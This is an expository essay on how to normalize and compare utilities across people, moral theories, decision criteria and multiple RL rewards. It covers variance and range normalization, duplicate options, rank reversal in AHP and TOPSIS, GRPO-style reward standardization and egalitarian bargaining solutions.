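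A narrow rule follows the more likely theory when there are only two options, so she will choose the bold option either way. But if theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it. So according to theory 1, always being bold has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always playing safe has a score of 4. The calculation for theory 2 is the same. She can tell in advance that the narrow rule will make her follow a plan that is worse according to both theories.

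A broad rule that covers both decisions avoids this. The two theories have the same scores in a different order, so they need no rescaling, and the safe option wins each time by 4 to 3.4. Gustafsson objects that what she should do now would then depend on options she can no longer reach, because the other decision won't arise once she has read the paper. I think this is the less serious problem. The other decision only helps to set a scale, and we can't tell from two options alone that one theory has more at stake in this choice than in others.

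### Can anyone apply a broad rule?

To use a broad rule, we need to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options, for example whether a lie is worse than 90% of everything a person could ever do. This is much harder than surveying the options in a single decision, and *Moral Uncertainty* gives this difficulty as one of its main reasons for choosing a narrow rule.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that broad rules are harder to use but don't think this is a strong objection, because they are proposing a *criterion of rightness* (an account of which choice is correct) rather than a *decision procedure* (a method for people to follow). A criterion can be true even if nobody can apply it exactly, and which procedure comes closest to it is a separate question.

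This is a reasonable reply if we want to know what a person really ought to do under moral uncertainty. It doesn't help if the normalization is meant to be a fair way of counting people's preferences or a convention for reaching agreement, because people can't agree to a count that nobody can carry out. A group would need a reference set in between, such as all the issues a town expects to settle this year. That set is still broad enough to give Ines, who cares only about the library, more influence over the library than over the swimming pool.

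### Where the weights could come from

An obvious choice is to weight each option or decision by the probability the decision-maker now gives it, but a theory's stakes can then change as those probabilities change. Suppose a theory objects only to lying, and half of the decision-maker's options involve lies. Variance normalization then gives a lie a stake of 2. If she moves to a job where only one option in a hundred involves a lie, the stake rises to about 10, although neither the theory nor her credence in it has changed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that she might then have to choose an option knowing that choosing it would change the scale and make her wish she had chosen another.

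They propose to use her *fundamental prior* instead, which is the unchanging set of probabilities she would start from before taking any evidence into account. Her prior is a psychological fact about her if probabilities are a matter of personal opinion, but if reason puts limits on probabilities, it limits her prior too. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on a prior she had in the past. He also reports Marcus Pivato's complaint that nobody has justified this choice of weights, which seems to be there only to make the theory work. Hardly anyone could say what their fundamental prior is, which is a practical difficulty because variance normalization can be very sensitive to it. In the lopsided version of Sophie's case, extreme options with a weight of one in a trillion are the reason she shouldn't lie to the murderer.

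Equal weights aren't clearly more neutral than unequal ones, because they depend on how finely we divide up the options. They also can't add up to 1 if there are infinitely many options.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, Armstrong instead applies the weights to *policies* and measures spread over them. A policy specifies what to do in every situation, and its utility is the expected utility of following it. This has the advantage of leaving out whatever nobody can influence. Suppose Hugo is terrified of an asteroid strike that nobody can cause or prevent. If we measure spread over outcomes, the strike can account for most of his spread and leave him with little influence over anything else. But the strike is equally likely under every policy, so it has no effect on his scale if we measure spread over policies.

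### People with different priors

When we use a fundamental prior for several people, we also have to decide whose prior to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that anyone who adds up people's preferences already has this problem. If people disagree about probabilities, a coherent social ranking can't match every unanimous preference, so we need a single set of probabilities anyway.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, explains where the conflict comes from. In a story that uses the numbers from his example, two friends can share a prize or bet it on a match, each backing a different team. Each is 90% sure of winning, and values the whole prize at 1 and losing at 0. The first friend values sharing at 0.9 and the second at 0.8. The first is indifferent between betting and sharing, and the second would rather bet, so a strict unanimity rule favours the bet.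 But they agree only because their beliefs are incompatible. If they both gave each team at least a 25% chance, they would both rather share.

The usual solution is to respect unanimity only when people agree about the probabilities of the outcomes. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that society must then use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. With further axioms, Brandl derives a rule that gives everyone's beliefs equal weight in the average and adds up their range-normalized utilities. On the average belief, each friend has an even chance of winning the bet. The total expected utility is 1 for betting and 1.7 for sharing, so they should share.

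Averaging could also supply common weights for variance normalization, though Brandl's axioms don't lead to that rule. But I doubt the reply that variance normalization creates no new problem. The bet causes trouble because its outcome is uncertain, whereas variance normalization needs common weights even when everybody knows what each option will lead to. Suppose two neighbours are equally afraid of losing their houses to a railway. One thinks that half of all routes would go through her house, and the other thinks that only one in 10,000 would go through his. If we measured each neighbour's spread with their own weights, a house would have a stake of 2 for her and 100 for him. She would have a fiftieth of his influence, and both would have a reason to say that the danger was remote.

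### Extra copies of an option

Even if Ana and Ben agree to weight all options equally, the result can depend on how they list the options. Ana wants P, Ben is equally happy with Q or R, and neither wants S. Variance normalization chose P from these four. If somebody adds two exact copies of P, each of the six options gets a weight of one sixth.

Half of the options now give Ana what she wants, so her standard deviation rises from 0.43 to 0.5. Only a third give Ben what he wants, so his falls from 0.5 to 0.47. The table shows the resulting gaps between P and Q.

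| Rule | Winner with four options | Ana's gap with copies | Ben's gap with copies | Winner with copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | Tie | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Maximum minus mean | Q | 2 | 1.5 | P |
| Mean minus minimum | P | 2 | 3 | Q |
| Variance | P | 2 | 2.12 | Q |
| MD | P | 2 | 2.25 | Q |
| MADAM | P | 2 | 3 | Q |

The choice reverses under every rule except range normalization. Under variance normalization, the copies of Ana's favourite option count against her, so Ben could force a tie by proposing one trivial variation on that option and win by proposing more.

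*Moral Uncertainty* answers that we should weight options by size. If we find that an option is really two options, we should divide its weight between them. P and its copies would then each have a weight of one twelfth, and both standard deviations would return to their original values. This works well when we are only describing the same possibilities in more detail, for example by distinguishing between flicking a switch to the left and flicking it to the right.

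Gustafsson objects that it doesn't work for duplicates that are really new. Suppose P is dinner at a pizzeria, and two identical pizzerias open next door. The prior probability of eating at one of the three is higher than that of eating at the first, so the new ones add weight. If all the restaurants had the same prior weight, a narrow rule would again give each of the six options a weight of one sixth, and Ben would win. A broad rule is safer here, because its reference set already includes dinners at pizzerias that haven't opened yet.

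Some axiomatic arguments for range normalization include an axiom that rules out any effect of duplicates. Dhillon and Mertens used one when they derived the rule in 1999, and Brandl adapts it. An option is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as some option on a shorter list, and the axiom requires society's ranking of the shorter list not to depend on people's preferences about redundant options. Brandl's reason is that people's utilities should trade off against each other in the same way however many options produce them.

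### Armstrong's comparison

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* tests five of the rules, leaving out MADAM. The mirror-image test reverses a person's preferences. Another test adds clones, meaning policies that are equally good for everyone. The last test concerns information that nobody cares about.

| Test | Range | Maximum minus mean | Mean minus minimum | Variance | MD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
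| Reversed preferences | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Clones | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Irrelevant information | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Irrelevant information can change the weights that variance normalization gives people. As before, Nora cares only about where the town puts its bus stop, and Omar cares only about keeping the pool open. Suppose the town will face just one of these decisions, with an even chance of each. A policy specifies what to do in both cases, and all policies have equal weight. Nora and Omar each have a standard deviation of 0.25. Now suppose the memo about the bus stop will be in black or blue ink, also with an even chance. Some policies now choose the north side if the ink is black and the south side if it is blue. These are halfway between best and worst for Nora, and they lower her standard deviation to 0.18.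 Variance normalization then gives her stake in the bus stop 1.41 times the weight of Omar's stake in the pool. With 100 equally likely colours of ink, it would give her ten times the weight.

Armstrong considers this a serious worry because the world is full of details like the colour of ink, and we can't leave them out if they affect the scales. He was surprised that range normalization, which he calls the dumbest of the rules, had the best formal properties.

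But the problem with ink comes from measuring spread over policies. Under the broad rule that averages the variance within each decision, the ink only splits the bus-stop decision into two versions, each half as likely. Nora's variance is the same in both, so her average doesn't change, and this form of variance normalization passes the test.

Range normalization passes the clone test because it ignores how many options there are at each level of utility. This helps with exact copies, but it causes the rule's worst results when options differ in ways people care about, such as letting Ines balance 100 opponents. Adding a single extreme option that isn't a copy can also change someone's range and reverse the choice. In a test for equal influence, I would treat these failures as more serious than a problem with copies, which we may be able to fix by changing the weights.

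A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested another test: whether we can estimate a scale from a sample. In the library case, 1,000 random lists of decisions would normally give an opponent's standard deviation to within a few percent. The range estimated from the same sample would be about 32, when the true range is 100. Sampling therefore makes broad variance normalization more practical than it first appears, at least when rare extremes contribute little to the variance.

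### What would you pay to take control?

Despite the results of his tests, Armstrong found maximum minus mean the most appealing rule, because someone with a goal is trying to improve on a random policy. He was uneasy about range normalization because it isn't clear why the worst possible policy should matter. In a later post, *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, he interprets most of the rules in terms of how much utility you would give up elsewhere to move from one way of deciding to another.

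| Rule | Moving from | Moving to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | Your worst enemy decides | You decide |
| Maximum minus mean | A random choice | You decide |
| Mean minus minimum | Your worst enemy decides | A random choice |
| MD | The worse of two random options | The better of the two |

Dividing by the answer gives each rule. Variance normalization doesn't fit this scheme because it squares the gaps.

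The scheme also suggests new rules, because we can put other policies in the "moving from" column. A random policy is a strange starting point, since it may include options that nobody would ever consider. Another commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed picking a party at random and using the policy that this party prefers. (The same discussion raised the idea of setting the value of one dollar equal for everyone.) Armstrong later developed the random-party idea into a rule that divides each person's utilities by

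s(u) = (expected utility if you decide) − (expected utility if a random party decides).

Ana and Ben each have an even chance of deciding. Each gets 1 if they decide themselves and an average of 0.5 if a random party decides. They therefore have the same scale and tie. Copies of P make no difference because the calculation doesn't require counting the options.

This rule counts popularity twice, a drawback Armstrong recognized. Suppose nine people share Ben's preferences and only one shares Ana's. If a randomly chosen party decides, Ben's side gets what it wants 90% of the time, so each member would gain only 0.1 from deciding and gets a scale of 10. Ana would gain 0.9 and gets a scale of 1.11. Ben's side then outweighs her by 90 to 1.11, or 81 to 1, instead of 9 to 1.

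### Sharing weight among copies

Another way to deal with duplicates is to keep variance normalization and make copies share their weight. This is easy for exact copies but harder for options that are only similar. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, studied the problem for AI benchmarks, where several similar tests can have too much influence on a model's overall score. Their approach requires first choosing a measure of distance between the items.

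One might want a group of near-copies to get almost the same total weight as one of them would get alone. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this can conflict with treating near-copies alike. Suppose three near-copies are far from a fourth option. If the three are equally far from each other, they should share half the weight and get a sixth each. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count almost as one, so they get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. The three can be as close together as we like in both cases, so a tiny change in their positions can cause a large change in their weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore settle for the weaker condition that adding a near-copy must barely change the weights of distant options.

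Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that works for any measure of distance. It connects any two options that are closer together than some threshold and puts options with exactly the same connections into one group. Each group gets an equal share of the weight, which its members divide equally. The method then averages the weights over a range of thresholds.

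In Ana and Ben's case, suppose P and its two variants are 0.1 apart, all other distances are at least 1, and we average over thresholds from 0 to 1. For the lowest tenth of the thresholds, all six options are separate, so the three versions of P have half the weight. For the rest, they form one group with a quarter of the weight. Their total weight averages 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.275, only slightly more than P's original 0.25. Ana's gap is then 2.24 and Ben's is 2.00, so P wins, as it did without the variants. With a million variants the gaps would be 2.14 and 2.01, and P would still win.

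So non-uniform weights can correct for duplicates, but we still have to decide what makes two options similar. If we go by Ana's and Ben's preferences, Q and R are also exact copies, since neither person cares which of them happens. That leaves three groups, each with a third of the weight. Ana likes one group and Ben likes another, so their utilities have equal spreads and their favorites tie. P's original victory depended on counting Q and R separately. If a third person joined who cared even slightly about the difference between Q and R, Q and R would become separate groups again, and Ana's scale would grow relative to Ben's.

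The argument from voting power suggests that we can merge copies that nobody could ever care to distinguish before measuring anyone's spread. It assumes that we don't yet know what everyone else wants, so that any two options are equally likely to be nearly tied. Such copies don't fit this assumption because they are always exactly tied, so the argument gives no reason to count them separately. On this view, Q and R keep separate weights, because someone else might care which of them happens even though Ana and Ben don't. Variance normalization then chooses P, however many copies of P anyone adds.

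## Rank reversal in multi-criteria and multi-objective decisions

Adding an option can change which of the existing options wins, even if the new one loses and is unlike all of them. Much of the research on this problem comes from *multi-criteria decision-making*, where one decision-maker adds up scores on several criteria instead of the utilities of several people.

Suppose a city compares three sites for a park on two equally important criteria, a wildlife rating and the number of residents within walking distance, in thousands. Site X scores (10, 4), Y scores (6, 9) and W scores (0, 0). The criteria have different units, so the city normalizes each one over the sites on its list and adds the results. Under range normalization, it divides the wildlife ratings by 10 and the resident numbers by 9. Y wins with 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, against 1 + 4/9 ≈ 1.44 for X and 0 for W.

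Then a fourth site, Z, comes up for sale. It is a car park in the city centre with no wildlife and 20,000 residents nearby, so it scores (0, 20). The second criterion now has a range of 20. X's total falls to 1 + 4/20 = 1.2, and Y's falls further, to 0.6 + 9/20 = 1.05. Z's total is 1. Adding Z has made the city prefer X to Y, even though the city isn't going to choose Z.

A *rank reversal* occurs when adding or removing an option changes the order of two others. It violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which in this field means that the order of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. (Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name keeps the set of options fixed and requires that the order of two options not depend on people's preferences about the others.) Adding up scores on fixed scales never causes a rank reversal, because the third option's scores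 don't affect the difference between the other two totals.

### A change in the exchange rate

Each normalization implies an exchange rate between the criteria. Before Z appeared, range normalization made 10 wildlife points worth 9,000 residents, or 900 residents per point. After Z appeared, a point was worth 2,000 residents. X has 4 more points than Y, and Y has 5,000 more residents nearby, so Y is ahead only if a point is worth less than 1,250 residents. The table gives the exchange rate under each rule, to the nearest ten.

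| Rule | Residents per wildlife point, without Z | With Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 900 | 2,000 |
| Maximum minus mean | 1,000 | 1,960 |
| Mean minus minimum | 810 | 2,060 |
| Variance | 900 | 1,770 |
| MD | 900 | 1,810 |
| MADAM | 900 | 1,560 |

Adding Z puts X ahead of Y under all six rules, though Z itself narrowly comes first under MADAM. With variance normalization, adding Z raises the standard deviation of the second criterion from 3.68 to 7.50 and barely changes that of the first. Y had led X by 3.90 to 3.52, but X now leads Y by 2.89 to 2.61. In each case, adding Z widens the spread of the criterion on which Z does well, so that criterion counts for less.

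Under range normalization, a new option changes the existing options' normalized scores only if its raw score is higher or lower than all of theirs. Under variance normalization, almost any new option changes them, though there are exceptions. D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci give the lists (0, 4, 3, 7) and (7, 4, 0, 3, 6, 1), which both have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so adding options with scores of 6 and 1 to the first list would leave its z-scores unchanged.

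The same numbers could be the utilities of two people. The first person prefers X, and she could get it by proposing Z, an option the second person loves but she likes no better than W. Under range normalization, she doesn't risk Z being chosen. Even if Z scored a million on the second person's scale, its normalized total would be 1, and X's would still be slightly more.

### The dispute over the Analytic Hierarchy Process

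The best-known argument about rank reversal concerns Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). The decision-maker compares the options two at a time on each criterion and states how many times better one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. AHP turns these ratios into a priority for each option on each criterion. In the *distributive mode*, the options' priorities on each criterion add up to 1. An option's score is the sum of its priorities, weighted by the importance of the criteria.

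*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) traces the systematic study of rank reversal to Belton and Gear, who showed in 1983 that adding a near-copy or a clearly worse option could change AHP's ranking of the others. Belton and Gear proposed dividing the priorities by the largest one instead of by their sum, but Saaty and Luis Vargas replied that this could reverse rankings too. The park example supports both criticisms, because if the priorities are proportional to the scores, dividing by the sum gives the same exchange rates as mean minus minimum, and dividing by the largest gives the same rates as range normalization.

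Belton and Gear replied that Saaty and Vargas had misread their procedure, which also required changing the criteria's weights. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) likewise argues that linking weighting to normalization prevents the reversals. For example, when adding Z widens the second criterion's range from 9 to 20, the city could multiply that criterion's weight by 20/9. X and Y would return to 1.44 and 1.6, and Z would win with 2.22.

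This works because it restores the old exchange rate of 900 residents per point, but the exchange rate then determines the result and the normalization makes no difference. The city can at least ask how many residents a wildlife point is worth. For two people's utilities, there may be no such rate to restore, since the normalization was meant to supply one.

In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) object to treating weights as mere scaling constants because, in their view, a weight expresses how important a criterion is. But it is hard to say what it means for wildlife and residents to be "equally important" without specifying how much wildlife and how many residents are at stake.

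They also describe a version of AHP that always preserves the order of the existing options. It divides by the largest priority in the first set of options and never rescales, so a later option can score above 1. In the park example, Z would again win with 2.22. But X would have won if the city had known about all four sites from the start, so the result depends on the order in which the sites came up for sale.

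AHP's ranking can change even when the list of options stays the same. Mazurek and Calvo examine a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a planned space station in pairs. In the manual, a preferred feature counts as twice as important as the other. When AHP is applied to six of these features, trash removal ranks just above a room table (0.163 to 0.162). If a preferred feature counts as six times as important, the table ranks higher (0.147 to 0.137), although the preferred feature in each pair is the same. Taking the geometric mean of each feature's ratios gives a tie for any multiple, because each of the two features was preferred to two others, lost to two and tied with one.

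### Can a reversal be reasonable?

Saaty and Vargas also argued that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker repeat a story about a woman who finds two hats she likes and leans towards the first. When the clerk finds another hat identical to the first, she buys the second one instead, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. They add that Luce and Raiffa discussed several versions of the independence condition in 1957 without concluding that a new option should never change the ranking of the existing ones.

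The woman is being reasonable because she wants a hat that nobody else has, and the extra hat makes the first one less likely to be unique. The city has no such concern about Y. The hat story therefore justifies reversals when people care how many similar options there are, but the distributive mode can also produce them when people don't care. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that rank reversal doesn't invalidate the method but does make it necessary to identify which situations the method suits.

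A better defence is that new options can carry information. Perhaps the planners didn't know what a good figure for nearby residents was. When they learn that 20,000 is possible, they may decide that 9,000 is less impressive. But if a developer then buys Z, the planners still have that information, while a normalization over the available options returns to its old scale and Y wins again. If Z is evidence about the right scale, the city should keep it in the reference set after it is sold, as a broad rule would.

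### TOPSIS and simulation studies

Another popular method, TOPSIS, ranks options by their distance from an ideal. Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, set out its steps. After normalizing and weighting the scores, the method constructs an ideal option from the best score on each criterion and an anti-ideal one from the worst. If an option's distance from the ideal is S⁺ and its distance from the anti-ideal is S⁻, its closeness is

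C = S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻),

and the option with the highest C wins.

In its original form, TOPSIS divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores on that criterion and measures Euclidean distance. For the park, this gives Y a closeness of 0.75 and X 0.65. When we add Z, X leads with 0.55, against 0.52 for Y and 0.51 for Z. The new site changes both the normalization and the ideal option.

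Shyur and Shih study what happens when a new option has the highest score on one criterion. If TOPSIS uses range normalization, every old option's score on that criterion shrinks by the same factor, which is 9/20 in the park example. They compare three measures of distance and conclude that Euclidean distance reduces reversals compared with Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps on all the criteria. Chebyshev distance, which counts only the largest gap, gives robust rankings but may not reflect smaller differences in performance. None of the three prevents the reversal between X and Y. With Manhattan distance and equal weights, TOPSIS ranks the sites exactly as range normalization does, because S⁺ and S⁻ add up to the same total for every site.

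Evidence on how often reversals happen is less clear. Shyur and Shih cite a 1998 comparison by Zanakis and colleagues as evidence that reversals are less of a problem in TOPSIS than in AHP. Saaty and his co-authors maintain that AHP's two modes and utility functions agree surprisingly often, except when there are copies or near-copies among the options. Many proposed repairs to TOPSIS rest on small examples, such as five options and two criteria. One simulation, with seven options and five criteria, had a reversal rate of zero under two normalizations, but Shyur and Shih argue that the method can still produce reversals.

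Jiang, Liao and De Baets (2024), in *A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal*, ran a much broader test, with thirty versions of twelve methods. Deleting the first- or last-ranked option was more likely to cause a reversal than deleting one in the middle for methods that score options directly on each criterion, but less likely for methods based on pairwise comparisons. The first result makes sense if the top- and bottom-ranked options tend to have the extreme scores that set the scale.

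### Fixed limits and their cost

The usual cure is to take the ends of each scale from outside the list of options. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, combine several proposals of this kind. On a criterion with weight w, a score g becomes

w(g − g⁻)/(g⁺ − g⁻),

where g⁻ and g⁺ are limits that stay the same whichever options are available. In TOPSIS, the same limits define the ideal and anti-ideal options, so a new option within them can't affect the order of the others.

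The limits can still determine the winner. Suppose the wildlife scale runs from 0 to 10. Y beats X by 1.35 to 1.33 if the scale for residents runs from 0 to 12,000, but X beats Y by 1.31 to 1.29 if it runs from 0 to 13,000. Neither upper limit is obviously better, and whoever chooses between them may already know which site each one favours.

Costa and colleagues point out that many criteria have no natural limits, or none that anyone knows. If a new option falls outside the limits the decision-maker has set, they must either discard it or change the limits, which makes reversals possible again. Limits that are too wide reduce a criterion's influence. On a test marked from 0 to 100, a score of 35 may be very good if everyone gets between 15 and 40. Dividing by 100 leaves the best and worst candidates only 0.25 apart, so the test has a quarter of the influence of an equally weighted criterion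 whose scores fill its scale.

In Costa and colleagues' method, the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable score and a desired score on each criterion. The method removes options that fall below a minimum before normalizing, and it treats scores above the desired level as equal to it. If the city required some wildlife, for example, Z would be removed and could not stretch the scale. If the city saw no benefit in having more than 10,000 residents nearby, Z would count as (0, 10), and Y would stay ahead with 1.5 to X's 1.4. Costa and colleagues demonstrate both steps on three toy examples. The decision-maker must be able to specify meaningful levels, which is easier for a city with a purpose in mind than for a group trying to scale its members' utilities.

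### Training a model on several rewards

Engineers face the same problem when they train a language model on more than one reward. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

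The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them up and then standardize the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the largest spread then dominates. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO instead standardizes each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71. This is variance normalization, with rewards in place of people and the sampled responses as the reference set.

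A test of MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese used one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For the Llama model, the readability scores had roughly three times the standard deviation of the accuracy scores. Training with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, partly because the model learned to write simple English instead of Japanese. MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly, to 0.69 and 0.66. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's.

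The results for Chinese were similar. The share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 15% to 69% under GRPO and fell to 6% under MO-GRPO. But when Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for answering in the wrong language, the share was 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO, and the judge rated the two methods almost equally (71.5% and 74%). So most of GRPO's failure here required both a poorly designed reward and a scale that gave that reward too much influence.

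They also tried fixed reference points, using means and standard deviations calculated in advance from older translation data. This prevented the failure too, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that the scale needs to be reasonable but doesn't need to be recalculated for each group. Fixed reference points have the same drawback here as in TOPSIS, since figures from one kind of text may not suit another. The Llama model's average readability score, for example, was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

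Standardizing within each group is a narrow rule, so the responses in a group can affect the order of the others. If three responses had the scores of X, Y and W on two rewards, training would encourage Y more than X, but if the model also produced Z, training would encourage X more. Some of this averages out over thousands of groups, but a reward's influence still varies from prompt to prompt. For example, the gap between passing and failing a test is 2 standard deviations when 8 of 16 responses pass, and 4.1 when 15 pass.

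Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, raise another objection to standardizing the total, which is that it can hide how many rewards the responses differ on. With two responses and two pass/fail rewards, the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 whether one response passes both tests and the other fails both, or they differ on only one test. Standardizing each reward separately and adding the results gives 1.41 and −1.41 in the first case and 0.71 and −0.71 in the second. GDPO does this and then standardizes the sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

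Liu and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, rewarding it for making the right calls and for following a format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model never learned the format.

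They then trained three models on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it broke the length limit less often with GDPO. On some easier tests, the two larger models were slightly more accurate with GRPO.

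However, equal spread didn't give the two rewards equal influence on what the models learned. Under both methods, the smallest model earned almost all of the reward for length within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. The standard deviation measures how much a reward varies across the current responses, but not how easily training can raise it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often it exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

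Changing the reward itself worked better. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, the larger model's AIME score under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Reducing the weight on length then relaxed the limit steadily, as they had intended.

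## Equal-gains rules

Every normalization so far measures how a person's utilities spread over a list of options, so the result can change with the list. Bargaining theorists instead compare people by how much each gains relative to a single reference outcome, which is what happens if they fail to agree.

A *bargaining problem* consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities the people can reach together, usually including those reached through lotteries. The *disagreement point* gives the utilities they get if they don't agree. The *equal-gains rule*, which economists call the egalitarian solution, picks the best feasible outcome at which everyone gains the same amount over the disagreement point. To find it, we start at the disagreement point and raise everyone's utility at the same rate until we reach the edge of the feasible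 set.

The best-known alternative comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 to choose the outcome with the highest product of gains.

### Dividing a pie

Suppose Ana and Ben must divide a pie, and neither gets any if they can't agree. Ana's utility from a share x is √x, so the first few bites matter most to her. Ben gets the rest, and his utility is 1 − x. Both have a utility of 0 at the disagreement point.

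Equal gains requires √x = 1 − x, which gives x = 0.38 and a gain of 0.62 for each person. The Nash product √x(1 − x) is highest at x = 1/3, and the sum √x + 1 − x is highest at x = 1/4. The table shows what happens to Ana's share if we rescale Ben's utility to 2(1 − x).

| Rule | Ana's share | Ana's share with Ben's units doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal gains | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Nash product | 0.33 | 0.33 |
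| Highest sum | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Scaling up Ben's utilities gives him less pie under equal gains, because each slice now counts as a larger gain and he needs less of it to match Ana's gain. It helps him under summing, because each slice adds more to the total when he gets it. Doubling his utilities doubles the Nash product for every division, so the best division stays the same.

Nalebuff's *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* sets out the four axioms from which Nash derived his rule. The outcome must be efficient, it must not depend on the units of anyone's utility, and it must give equal gains when the problem is symmetric. The fourth axiom is that removing other options from the feasible set must not change the chosen outcome. If the edge of the feasible set is a straight line, we can rescale the utilities until the problem is symmetric, so the solution is the midpoint.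 If the edge is curved, we draw the tangent at the point with the highest product of gains. That point is the midpoint of the tangent between the two axes, so it solves the larger problem bounded by the tangent, and by the fourth axiom it solves the original problem too.

### Settling one thing at a time

The main argument for equalizing gains, even though the result depends on units, is that other rules can leave people worse off when their options improve. Suppose the possible gains for (Ana, Ben) are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery among these. The Nash rule gives each of them 0.75. If a new option offers (1, 0.7), the Nash rule switches to it, and Ben's gain drops to 0.7 even though all the old options are still available. The equal-gains rule instead uses a lottery between the new option and (0, 1), which raises both gains from 0.75 to 0.77.

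*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai 1977) introduced two conditions that rule out results like Ben's, and *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch 2012) restates them. *Monotonicity* requires that nobody lose when more options become available and the disagreement point stays the same. *Step-by-step negotiation* requires that people reach the same final outcome if they first settle a smaller problem and treat its solution as the new disagreement point.

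If nobody can end up below the current disagreement point, the step-by-step condition implies monotonicity, because settling the old problem first guarantees everyone at least what they had. The condition also keeps people's gains in a fixed ratio. Suppose Ana and Ben can divide 1 unit of gain in any way they like, and the rule gives her 0.6 and him 0.4. If they have 2 units to divide, they can settle the first unit this way and then face a copy of the original problem. As long as the rule depends only on gains, they get another 0.6 and 0.4. Repeating the argument with other amounts puts all these solutions on one line, where Ana gains 1.5 times as much as Ben.

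The solution to every other problem, including the pie, then lies on the same line. For any point on the line just short of the edge of the feasible set, Ana and Ben could first settle a smaller problem whose solution is that point. Neither can end up with less than that point gives them, so the final outcome must be where the line meets the edge.

However, the argument doesn't explain the 3-to-2 ratio. Kalai's conditions lead to a family of *proportional* rules, one for each ratio, and equal gains is the 1-to-1 rule. Giving Ana 1.5 times Ben's gain is the same as multiplying Ben's utilities by 1.5 and then equalizing gains. So the conditions require equal gains on some common scale but don't determine which one.

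In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, Myerson (1977) reached a similar conclusion from four conditions. The outcome must leave no way to make both people better off, and both must gain from agreeing. A composition condition links the solutions of successive bargaining problems, serving the same role as Kalai's step-by-step condition. A uniformity condition requires that utilities can be relabelled to move any disagreement point to zero without affecting the solution. The relabelling need only preserve each person's ranking, so the scales on which gains are equal can be nonlinear functions of the original utilities as well as multiples of them. For example, if Ana's scale is the square of her utility, her scale equals her share of the pie, and equal gains gives her half.

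Later work replaces some of these conditions but doesn't fill the gap. Rachmilevitch considers people who know their disagreement point but not whether some extra options will become available. He requires that they can sign an interim deal that is better for everyone than disagreement and doesn't affect the final outcome, whether or not the options become available. Together with a few weak conditions, this again gives the proportional rules. Bossert and Peters (2021), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, also get these rules, using a condition on changes in one person's fallback. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend equal gains to groups in which some members can also cooperate without the rest. They find that, given other weak axioms, only egalitarian rules are monotonic, but these rules also compare gains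 in utilities that someone has already put on a common scale.

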